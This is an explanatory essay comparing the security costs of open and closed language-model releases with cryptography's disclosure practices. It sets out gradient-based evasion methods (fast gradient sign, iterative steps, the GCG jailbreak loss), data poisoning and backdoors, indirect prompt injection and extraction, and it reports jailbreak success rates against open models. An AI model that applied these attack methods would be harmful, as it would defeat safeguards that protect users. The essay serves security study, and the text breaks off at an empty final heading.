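# The security cost of publishing AI model weights and training data

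## What a model release discloses and what an attacker wants

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. An attacker may want such a system to make a mistake, reveal its training data, or learn something harmful during training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the field to work from 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. Researchers turned to image classifiers around 2013 and have recently moved on to language models. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) argues that this move has made it hard even to define a successful attack, because deciding whether a paragraph of text is harmful takes judgement, whereas checking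 whether a classifier mislabelled a picture does not.

Some language model developers offer access only through a paid service. Others let anyone download the finished model, and a few also publish the training data and code. Any of these disclosures might help an attacker, and how much it helps depends on what is published and on the attack.

### Weights, data, gradients and fine-tuning

A language model is a long calculation that takes in a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the values of the many adjustable numbers in this calculation, called weights or parameters. The model gets those values from its training data. One example is Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki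 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models of the first version have 8 billion and 70 billion weights and were trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 200 tokens for each weight of the larger model, which is too much text for the weights to store word for word, though language models in general do retain some passages.

Training works by correction. Software compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next and computes a single number for the error, the loss. Write it L(w, x), since it depends on the weights w and on the input x. The gradient is the list of slopes ∂L/∂w, one for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little and all the others stayed put. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope,

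w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this across the data. An attacker can turn the same calculus around. They choose a loss of their own, low when the model gives the output they want, keep the weights fixed and compute ∂L/∂x, the slopes for the input. These show which small change to a picture would move the output furthest. (Prompts are harder, because text comes in whole tokens and nobody can raise a word by a thousandth.) Computing the slopes exactly takes the weights.

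Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. It costs far less than training from scratch, and anyone who has the weights can do it, including someone who wants to remove the refusals.

### What a developer can publish

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) splits a release into weights, data and pipeline, each of which a developer can publish or withhold separately.

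A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run, inspect and change it. Open data covers every stage of training, from the first pass over web text to the examples that teach refusal. A developer can meet this definition by publishing most of the data, or a list of web addresses precise enough for others to rebuild the collection. A description that depends on an unreleased filtered subset does not qualify. An open pipeline includes at least documentation and the code for filtering the data and for training, testing and serving the model. Many developers also publish settings, logs and intermediate snapshots of the weights, but Zingg and colleagues found no agreement on which of these the term requires.

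A fully open model has all three, and a closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service that its developer or a licensed host runs. Zingg and colleagues sorted current models as follows in October 2026:

| Weights | Data | Pipeline | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | closed | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3 |
| closed | one or both open | one or both open | no notable examples |
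| open | closed | closed | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 3 |
| open | open | closed | Zyphra's Zamba2, SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) |
| open | closed | open | ALIA (Spain) |
| open | open | open | Ai2's OLMo series, EleutherAI's Pythia, Apertus 1.5 |

The boundaries between release categories are less sharp than a table suggests. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 counts as fully open, although the company withholds some training data that it has no right to redistribute. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more thorough release that covers the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, snapshot, data point and software dependency. Even a release this thorough can leave a gap, because developers often train on text written by another model, which may be closed.

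In practice, openness usually means open weights. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* reports that over half of the models commercially available in April 2025 were open-weight, and Xu and colleagues observe that even the strongest open releases typically come without data, code or recipes. No notable developer publishes its data while keeping its weights closed, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how open data alone helps an attacker.

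### Attacks before, during and after training

Data poisoning is the earliest attack in a model's life. The attacker plants material where a developer is likely to collect it, so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Around 2016, according to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that it would let later malicious messages through. In the same year, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than a day. Both systems were easy for attackers to reach because they kept learning after release. When a model learns from a fixed collection, the attacker has to plant the material before the developer gathers it, usually without knowing when that will be.

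A poisoner who wants to stay unnoticed can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that works normally unless a small checkerboard appears in the corner of a picture, in which case it always answers with the class the attacker picked. Someone with access to the training run can get the same result by altering the code, the weights or the order in which the data arrives.

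Once the model is in use, the attacker can try evasion, which means crafting an input that makes the model err or break its rules. In 2022 US prosecutors said a New Jersey man had worn various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition of ID.me, an identity-checking service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The equivalent for a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets it to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

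Wearing a wig requires neither gradients nor model weights. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had been uncertain about and found 100 evasive inputs. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Much real evasion is this crude, so an attack that becomes easier when weights are available does not necessarily become more common.

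Extraction also happens after training, and the term covers two different attacks. Training-data extraction recovers passages of the training data from a model. Hintersdorf and colleagues imagine a user who types "My social security number" and the model completing the sentence with a real person's number. A weaker attack, membership inference, only determines whether a given record was in the training data, but this can still be damaging. If a hospital trained a model on its cancer patients' records, learning that someone's record was among them would reveal that person's diagnosis.

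Model extraction copies a closed model's parameters or behaviour using its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the replies. Companies routinely use distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's output, on their own models. Anthropic objected because these laboratories had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Nobody needs to extract a model whose weights are already public, but an attacker with a good copy of a closed model can study it at leisure and prepare other attacks on the original.

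### How much the attacker knows

An attacker with no access to the target model can at best prepare an attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and see outputs. Some services return only an answer, while others also return the probabilities behind it, which the attacker can use to estimate some of the gradients they cannot compute. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute anything from them, including gradients. Grey-box access is a loose term for anything between black-box and white-box access.

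*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of this kind for outside evaluators, but the scale fits attackers equally well. It classes a model's output probabilities as grey-box access, while Vassilev and colleagues treat them as black-box. A more important difference is that a white-box attacker in the NIST taxonomy also knows the training data, so somebody who has downloaded Llama 4 without its data would have only grey-box knowledge. Charnock and colleagues put access to the model on one scale and information about it, such as its training data and safeguards, on another. This division suits the question of publication better, because developers can release weights and data separately.

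White-box access also allows more kinds of attack on language models than it did on image classifiers. Rando and colleagues point out that the strongest attackers in the older research could read the weights but were not supposed to change them, because fine-tuning a classifier until it fails would prove nothing. Somebody who wants forbidden instructions from a language model can retrain it or cut parts out of it, and does not care if it gets worse at everything else.

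### Four adversaries and what a release could give them

Zingg and colleagues distinguish four adversaries, and each of them stands in a different relation to a published model.

The inference-time adversary can influence the model only through its input. This adversary may be a user who jailbreaks the model to get instructions for a weapon, or a shopkeeper who hides a command in a product page so that other people's shopping agents buy the more expensive item. The second attack is called indirect prompt injection. Open weights could let the adversary compute gradients and fine-tune a copy of the model, and attacks developed on an open model might also work on closed ones. Open data could reveal which languages the safety training covered thinly, and an open pipeline could reveal how the guardrails work. But black-box attacks often succeed already, so assessments should measure the advantage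 that openness adds.

The external poisoner has no access to the developer's systems and can only plant data or models where others will pick them up. They might post text on a forum that developers scrape, which would give them control of a tiny share of the training data. They could learn where to post from a published list of sources, and what will get through from published filtering code. Or they might use the published weights to make a doctored copy of a popular model and pass it off as the original on a lookalike website.

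Publication does little to help a malicious insider attack, because an engineer who slips in poisoned examples to make the model write insecure code already has access to the training pipeline. It also does little to help a malicious developer, such as an organisation that might ship an agent that secretly sends its users' data back to the organisation. For both, the question is whether outsiders with the weights, data and code could find what was hidden, or at least confirm that the published weights came from the published data. Reviewers can often make similar checks on open-source software, but learned models differ from software in ways that make it doubtful that outsiders could do the same for them.

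Hintersdorf and colleagues reviewed the attacks on learned models one by one and judged that all of them are possible to some extent without full access, but inherently harder. Three years later, Zingg and colleagues similarly concluded that open weights above all, but also open data and an open pipeline, can raise an attacker's rate of success. If they are right, secrecy protects a learned model to some degree. This conflicts with the usual view among security engineers, who distrust secret designs. In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, so a good cryptographer would take a benefit from secrecy as a sign that something is wrong with the design. Open-source programmers go further and hold that with enough independent reviewers every bug comes to light.

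## Why cryptography publishes its designs

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883). The second, which became known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into the enemy's hands. In an army, many people handle the same system, and the enemy may capture any of them. By secrecy he meant hiding the material part of the system, such as its tables, codebooks or machines. The third requirement dealt separately with the key, which users must be able to remember without written notes and change whenever they like.

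The American mathematician Claude Shannon turned the principle into a working assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949): the enemy knows the system being used. Cryptographers call this Shannon's maxim. He considered it pessimistic, and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, because designers should expect others to find out how their systems work. It also makes security something a designer can calculate. Shannon described a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each key k, which turn a message M into an encrypted text

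E = T_k(M).

When a cipher's design is public, an attacker lacks only the key. If the best available attack is to try every key, the time it takes depends on the number of keys. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine testing a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Nobody can make a similar estimate of how long a hidden design will stay secret, because that depends on when someone steals a manual or takes a device apart.

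Hiding the design also makes all users depend on one secret. Every copy of the device contains it, so the first person to extract it can use it against everyone. Keys differ from user to user, so a thief who steals one can read only the messages it protects.

Kerckhoffs and Shannon told designers to assume that the enemy knows the design, but neither required them to publish it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, accept that a well-built system may be harder to attack if its owner also hides how it works. They object to security through obscurity, which means relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it gives owners false confidence and, in the experience of security researchers, makes designs worse over time. Cryptographers publish their designs so that other people can attack them.

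### How public attack improves a design

In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers from any country to propose a replacement for the US government's ageing standard cipher. It accepted 15 designs the following year, published them all and asked everyone, including the competitors, to break them. Cryptographers broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, at the conference where the company presented it. NIST reduced the field to five in 1999, chose a Belgian design called Rijndael in 2000 and adopted it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

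Cryptographers have kept attacking AES ever since, usually in weakened versions. The 128-bit version scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and researchers measure how many of those rounds they can break. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview made the best attack on a 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical because it requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, and it does not work on the full 10 rounds. But users can learn from results like this how much safety margin is left, which they could not learn about a cipher that only its owner had tested.

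Public attacks can also remove a bad design before anyone depends on it. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, that its designers submitted to NIST as protection against future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Mythos found a symmetry in its mathematics that speeds up the search for the key. This took Mythos 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the symmetry cut the expected work of finding the key from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of 67 million. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security but take away much of the scheme's appeal. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026). Researchers broke an earlier candidate, SIKE, even more completely, in an hour on a laptop.

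Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in July. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, in which the finder warns the people who can fix the problem and gives them time to act before publishing. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately, so attackers may be able to use the method before anyone has a defence.

MIFARE Classic shows what can happen without public review. Transport systems in London and elsewhere used this contactless card for tickets, and from 1994 its manufacturer (Philips, later NXP) kept its cipher secret. In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008), Karsten Nohl, David Evans and colleagues described how they photographed the chip's layers under a microscope and worked out the cipher from its circuits. The key had only 48 bits, short enough for an attacker to try every possibility, and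 the card's random numbers were predictable. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands soon showed how to recover keys in seconds. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop them from publishing, and lost. Any cryptographer could have objected to a 48-bit key in the 1990s, but by 2008 the industry had sold about a billion cards.

### Two tests for a secret

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning models have adopted Kerckhoffs's principle for their experiments. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that anyone who proposes a defence should assume the attacker knows exactly how it works, even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model. A defence that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box one, but the reverse is not always true. This strictness was justified because other researchers had quickly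 broken most of the defences published by then.

They do allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it generally passes two tests. The secret must be easy to replace, so that a defender who suspects a leak can efficiently generate a new one. It must also be impossible to extract, meaning an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it.

Random numbers drawn afresh for every input pass both tests. Suppose instead that a defender picks one random vector r and adds it to every output of a model f, so that users see

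y = f(x) + r.

An attacker who knows what f(x) should be subtracts it from y and has r after a single query.

A 128-bit AES key is easy to replace and hard to work out from its use. To replace it, its owner generates 16 new random bytes, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. A thief who has the old key can still read any old messages they recorded, but not new ones. After 25 years of trying, cryptographers know of no practical way to work out the key from AES's inputs and outputs.

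Model weights fail the first test by a wide margin. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion of them, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. If a closed model of that size leaked, its developer would have to train it again. Training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. Retraining would also restore less security than replacing an AES key does, because the thief would still have a working model, and a new model trained on the same data might share the flaws that the thief had found in the old one.

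Weights also do badly on the second test. Every answer a model gives depends on its weights and so reveals something about them, which is why companies worry about rivals who collect millions of answers to train their own models. Training data does no better, because leaving a leaked medical record out of the next dataset doesn't restore the patient's privacy. Developers can replace a data filter much more easily, but the new filter only helps the next model.

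A company may still have good reasons to guard its weights as valuable property. But a model that is safe only while nobody copies its weights relies on one enormous secret, which is the same for every user and very expensive to change. Some researchers have tried to give models a small, replaceable key instead.

### Transparency in AI and the record of open-source software

Hall and colleagues think AI developers should learn from the long argument over secrecy in computer security. Engineers in both fields build systems too complex to describe in full, so they need explicit models of what a system does and does not guarantee. Computer security improved once outsiders could look for faults, report them and publish what they found. People cannot opt out of automated decisions about bail, just as they cannot opt out of banking. Most of them will never understand either technology, so they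 need others who can check it for them.

This is an argument for transparency in general, and Hall and colleagues say that the security of AI systems is not their focus. They concede that security by transparency does not require disclosing every detail, and that experts disagree about which kinds of access to a model are necessary or sufficient. They also accept that modern AI raises difficulties that other security-critical systems do not, and they leave some of these as open questions.

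Zingg and colleagues explain more specifically how model weights differ from software. Programmers write code for other people to read, but nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading them how the model will behave. Anyone can compile code cheaply and get the same program every time, whereas training is expensive and, at the largest scale, gives different weights each time. A reviewer who finds a flaw in a model also has no simple and reliable way to patch it.

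Even for software, the evidence that openness improves security is weaker than its supporters often suggest. Open-source programmers' faith in large numbers of reviewers, known as the "many eyes" claim, goes back to Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997). The security engineer Ross Anderson replied in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that openness helps attackers as well. He started from an observation about large programs: after testers have spent a time t removing bugs, new ones turn up at a rate of about K/t, where K is a constant. Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. The testers' work is then worth only t/λ, and they leave more bugs behind, enough to give a rate of λK/t. But an hour of the attacker's work is also worth only 1/λ as much, so the attacker finds bugs at a rate of

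(λK/t) × (1/λ) = K/t,

which is the same as for the open program.

Anderson presented this as an ideal case and expected real systems to depart from it, for example when a vendor is slow to issue patches. The two effects cancel only if defenders fix the bugs they find, and this condition is harder to meet with open weights. An attacker who downloads a model benefits immediately from being able to study it, whereas a developer who learns of a flaw may have no robust way to repair it and cannot fix the copies that other people are running.

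In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), Guido Schryen compared the published vulnerabilities of 17 widely used open and closed programs. He found no significant difference in severity between the two groups, and concluded that how well a program was patched depended on its developers' policy and hardly at all on whether its source was open. His data covers only the flaws that people found and reported, so an open program and a closed one with similar records could differ in how many bugs remain hidden. Still, if openness alone made software much safer, this comparison should have shown some sign of it.

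Heartbleed is the best-known failure of public review of code. It was a bug in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library used by a large share of the world's websites. A programmer had left out a check on the length of a message, so anyone on the internet could read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, which might contain passwords or the server's private key. The faulty code was released publicly in March 2012, but it was April 2014 before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently found the bug. Few people had been looking, because OpenSSL had very little money and a tiny team. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier for the point that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. They also cite a concern that the people who benefit from open-source software have too little incentive to work on it.

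Once someone had found Heartbleed, though, the repair was quick. OpenSSL's developers released a corrected version, and website owners installed it and replaced any keys that might have leaked. The shortage of reviewers may also be easing, since Mythos has found coding errors in several major cryptographic libraries, but attackers with similar models can search for such errors too.

### Public designs and withheld attacks

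Public review can also miss flaws for a very long time. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical flaws in cryptography that internet users rely on. The flaws had been there from the start, but the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They told the US government before the announcement, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

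Such failures are possible because nobody has proved that this kind of cryptography is secure. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that most of it relies on problems that are easy to set and appear hard to solve, such as finding the two large primes that someone has multiplied together. Years of failed attacks are good evidence that a problem is hard, but someone can still find a new way to solve it.

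A replacement was ready because NIST had already run another open competition to find algorithms that would survive quantum computers. The resulting standards rest on different mathematics that does not share the newly found weaknesses. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move to these standards faster. Eight technology companies backed the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The federal government had already moved its own deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027.

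Two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, have come under attack as well. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems from the family of mathematics behind them. A group of outside cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The new attack would take vastly more computation against the standards as people use them today than the best older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. But it suggests that larger versions of the standards would gain less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed, and CIRG expects others to improve it soon. CIRG advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, to combine schemes based on different mathematics where they can, and to build systems in which they can quickly replace any one scheme. Otto reports that the NSA also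 stressed that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength. This advice extends the first of the two tests for a secret to the public part of the system.

Within a week, Anthropic had published one attack and withheld another. The published attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, so cryptographers can study it without putting anyone at risk. The withheld findings concern systems that people rely on now. Withholding them for a time is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, which is about the designs of systems. Those designs remain public, so people can still look for flaws in them. Publishing an attack too early can give criminals a method before users have had time to switch.

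A withheld attack is also hard to keep secret, because other people can discover it independently. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of such findings but opposes slowing down the research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries. She is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer and co-founded an encryption company. Secrecy also hurts defenders. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government will not identify the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain the problem are staying quiet, which leaves other people to panic. In posts collected by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare said he had been briefed and could not give all the details, but told readers to assume that the problem affected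 anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older methods. Outsiders cannot check these findings, whereas anyone could run the code that Anthropic released with its attack on HAWK.

Cryptographers can accept these drawbacks for a while because the delay gives users time to install something better. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in a closed model can similarly warn the developer and wait for it to change the service. If the weights are public, the developer can release a corrected model, but attackers can keep using the old one, so a waiting period protects much less.

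## Computing evasive inputs from the weights

Someone who downloads a model can run it in private as often as they like and compute its exact gradients, which show how small changes to each part of an input would affect the output. This can be a large advantage because an input has thousands of parts that an attacker could change, and most combinations of changes achieve nothing.

### The worst small change to a picture

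Suppose an image filter multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the results and blocks the picture if the total is above zero:

s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n + b.

An attacker wants to lower the score s without visibly altering the picture, so they change each pixel value by at most a small amount ε. Where a weight is positive, a darker pixel lowers the score, and where it is negative, a brighter one does. The best attack uses the whole allowance on every pixel:

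η = −ε · sign(w),

where η is the list of changes and sign(w) is +1 or −1 for each weight. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No other change within the limit can do better, because every pixel already contributes as much as it can.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one for each of three colours in each pixel. Let these values run from 0 to 1, let every weight have size 0.01, and let ε be 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The score then falls by

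3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

An attacker who does not know the weights might toss a coin for each value and move it up or down by the same ε. Most of these changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017,

as often in the wrong direction as in the right one. The computed change is 55 times as effective, and the gap widens with larger pictures, because its effect grows with the number of values while the effect of random changes grows with the square root. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, the factor is 388.

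Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why classifiers that do well on ordinary pictures fail on slightly altered ones. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. When they changed every pixel by a quarter of the range between white and black, in the direction the formula gives, it got 99% wrong, although people can still read such digits easily.

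An outsider could work out the same directions by changing one value at a time and watching the score. For the 32-by-32 picture this takes 3,073 queries, one for the original and one for each value. Someone with the weights can get all 3,072 slopes from a single backward pass, which works through the calculation in reverse and takes about as much computation as running the model once or twice more. The outsider also needs the service to return an exact score. If it returns only "blocked" or "allowed", changing one pixel usually won't change the result.

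### Repeated steps in deep networks

A linear classifier has the same slopes for every picture, so an outsider who has measured them once can reuse them, but a deep network's slopes differ from picture to picture. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss in place of the linear classifier's weights and altered each picture in a single step. On handwritten digits, one deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

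*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear ones, an idea that inspired an attack called the fast gradient sign method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation and found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The linear explanation is therefore incomplete at best, although the attack works.

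If the slopes change along the way, a gradient measured at the start soon goes out of date. Attackers get round this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient after each:

x ← clip(x − α · sign(∂L/∂x)).

Here L is the attacker's own loss, α is the step size, and "clip" brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also covers versions that carry over some momentum from earlier steps. An attacker with the weights needs twenty backward passes to take twenty steps, while an outsider who measured every slope would need more than 60,000 queries. Outsiders can instead make rough estimates from fewer queries or compute gradients on a different model, but these methods are less exact.

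On images, such programs found better attacks than people did. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this is unusual in computer security, where people normally devise the best attacks and programs only assist.

Developers can make a network more resistant through adversarial training, which means computing attacks during training and teaching the network to classify the results correctly. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, this cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, for the same reason that random noise makes a poor attack. But Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that developers almost never use the best defences of this kind. These defences take a lot of computing power, make the model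 worse at its ordinary work, and usually stop only a narrow class of attacks.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation, but several made the gradient useless without making the model any safer. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine had said that their defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they disrupted the attacker's calculation without removing the harmful inputs.

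The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can keep an attacker from getting useful gradients. It can include a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. It can add randomness, so that the gradient differs every time. Or it can pass the input through so many rounds of calculation that the gradients shrink to nothing or become enormous. An attacker who knows which method a defence uses can work around it, for example by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation or by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

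Hiding the gradient is a form of security through obscurity, even when the designers publish everything, because it protects the model only until somebody finds another way to compute evasive inputs. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as a warning sign when black-box attacks succeed against a defence and white-box attacks fail. An attacker with the weights can always ignore them and use the black-box attack, so a white-box attack that does worse was badly designed. The same check is useful for reading experiments on language models.

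### Why prompts are harder

Because prompts consist of whole tokens, an attacker cannot change them in small steps. Zou and colleagues found a way to use gradients anyway, which they called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The attacker adds a string of tokens s to a forbidden request x and looks for the string that minimises

L(s) = −log p(y* | x, s),

where y* is the opening of a reply that complies with the request and p is the probability that the model gives it. The loss covers only the opening because a model that has begun to comply usually carries on.

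The gradient estimates how much each possible replacement token would lower this loss. The estimate assumes a small change, and swapping tokens is a large one, so attackers can use it only to rank the candidates. They must then run the model on the most promising ones to see which work. Nasr and colleagues point out that the original version of GCG takes 500 rounds of 512 model runs each, or 256,000 runs, to find a string of 20 tokens.

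This was a large advance in 2023. GCG got the small open chatbot Vicuna to produce 88 of 100 harmful texts word for word, whereas an earlier gradient method managed 25. But Vicuna had little training in refusing, and two years later Nasr and colleagues still called gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommended methods that work directly on text. The difficulty is specific to text, since an attacker can adjust pixels if the model also accepts pictures. Zou and colleagues mention earlier work on such models, in which it was often enough to control the first token of the reply.

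### Attacks on the same model with and without its weights

The fairest way to measure the value of the weights is to attack the same model with and without them. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) did this in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They applied five unlearning methods developed by other researchers to make each model forget dangerous knowledge, then asked multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

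Llama-3-8B originally answered 69.13% of the biology questions correctly. After unlearning with a method called OrthoGrad, it scored 27.42%, which suggested that almost all of this knowledge was gone. An improved version of GCG, a white-box attack that uses the weights to search for prompts, raised the score to 62.45%, recovering about five-sixths of the loss, so the knowledge was still in the weights. Two black-box attacks, in which another language model repeatedly rewrote the prompts, did not recover it and left the score at 24.74%. Averaged over all five unlearning methods on this model, the white-box attack reached 51% and both black-box attacks stayed at about 25%.

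The results were less clear elsewhere. When Diamant and colleagues used ELM on Zephyr-7B, a multi-turn black-box attack recovered more biology knowledge (54.05%) than GCG did (49.25%). No attack recovered much after RMU. On Llama-3-8B, GCG raised the biology score only from 24.98% to 28.12%. But RMU had also destroyed harmless knowledge. After RMU, the same model correctly answered only 26% of the safe questions on neighbouring topics that it had answered correctly before.

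These experiments may also exaggerate the value of weights for ordinary jailbreaks. The black-box attacks were designed to overcome refusals, but a model that has unlearned something gives a wrong answer instead of refusing, so the attacks may be poorly suited to it.

### Comparing open models with closed ones

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared jailbreaks more broadly in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). They disguised 100 harmful requests with 16 black-box attacks, sent them to 11 models, and had another language model judge the answers. Five of the models were small open ones that they ran themselves. They reached the other six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, only through a service.

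The attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time against the open models and 26.5% of the time against the models behind a service. The attacks did not use the weights, so this gap does not show that publishing weights makes models less safe. Even without an attack, the open models complied with 36.0% of the harmful requests, compared with 10.3% for the models behind a service. The attacks turned safe answers into harmful ones at nearly the same rate in both groups, 21.2% and 20.4%, a difference well within the margin of error.

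The groups also differ in size, safety training and the filters that a service may add, so a simple comparison cannot isolate the effect of openness. One of the six models behind a service, DeepSeek-V3, has open weights. A low success rate can also reflect a model's limited ability rather than its safety. In about a fifth of cases, a small open model that had answered the plain request failed to give a harmful answer to the disguised one, often because it could not understand the disguised request.

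Hong and colleagues also tested the open models with four attacks that need a local copy of the model. On average, these turned safe answers into harmful ones 22.5% of the time, hardly more often than the black-box attacks did. IFSJ and AutoDAN, which search using the model's output scores and do not compute gradients, produced harmful answers 72.2% and 60.9% of the time. The two attacks that use gradients, COLD and GCG, produced them 27.8% and 8.2% of the time, both below the 36.0% rate with no attack.

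The warning sign from image research suggests that a result like GCG's reflects a weak search more than robust models. Hong and colleagues tested one candidate per round, while the original method tests 512, which may explain much of the failure.

Averages also understate what a determined attacker can do, because such a person would use whichever attack works best. Hong and colleagues' results for the most successful attack on each open model look like this:

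| Model | Harmful answers with no attack | Best black-box attack | Best attack that needs a local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Phi-4-instruct | 18.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 97.0% | 78.0% |

The best black-box attack succeeded 84.6% of the time on average. An attacker with a local copy can also use gradient searches, which raises the average by six percentage points, to 90.6%. That is a real advantage, but attackers usually succeeded without the weights. The gap might be wider with stronger gradient searches, or with models that resist black-box attacks better than these five did.

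### What it helps to know about a defence

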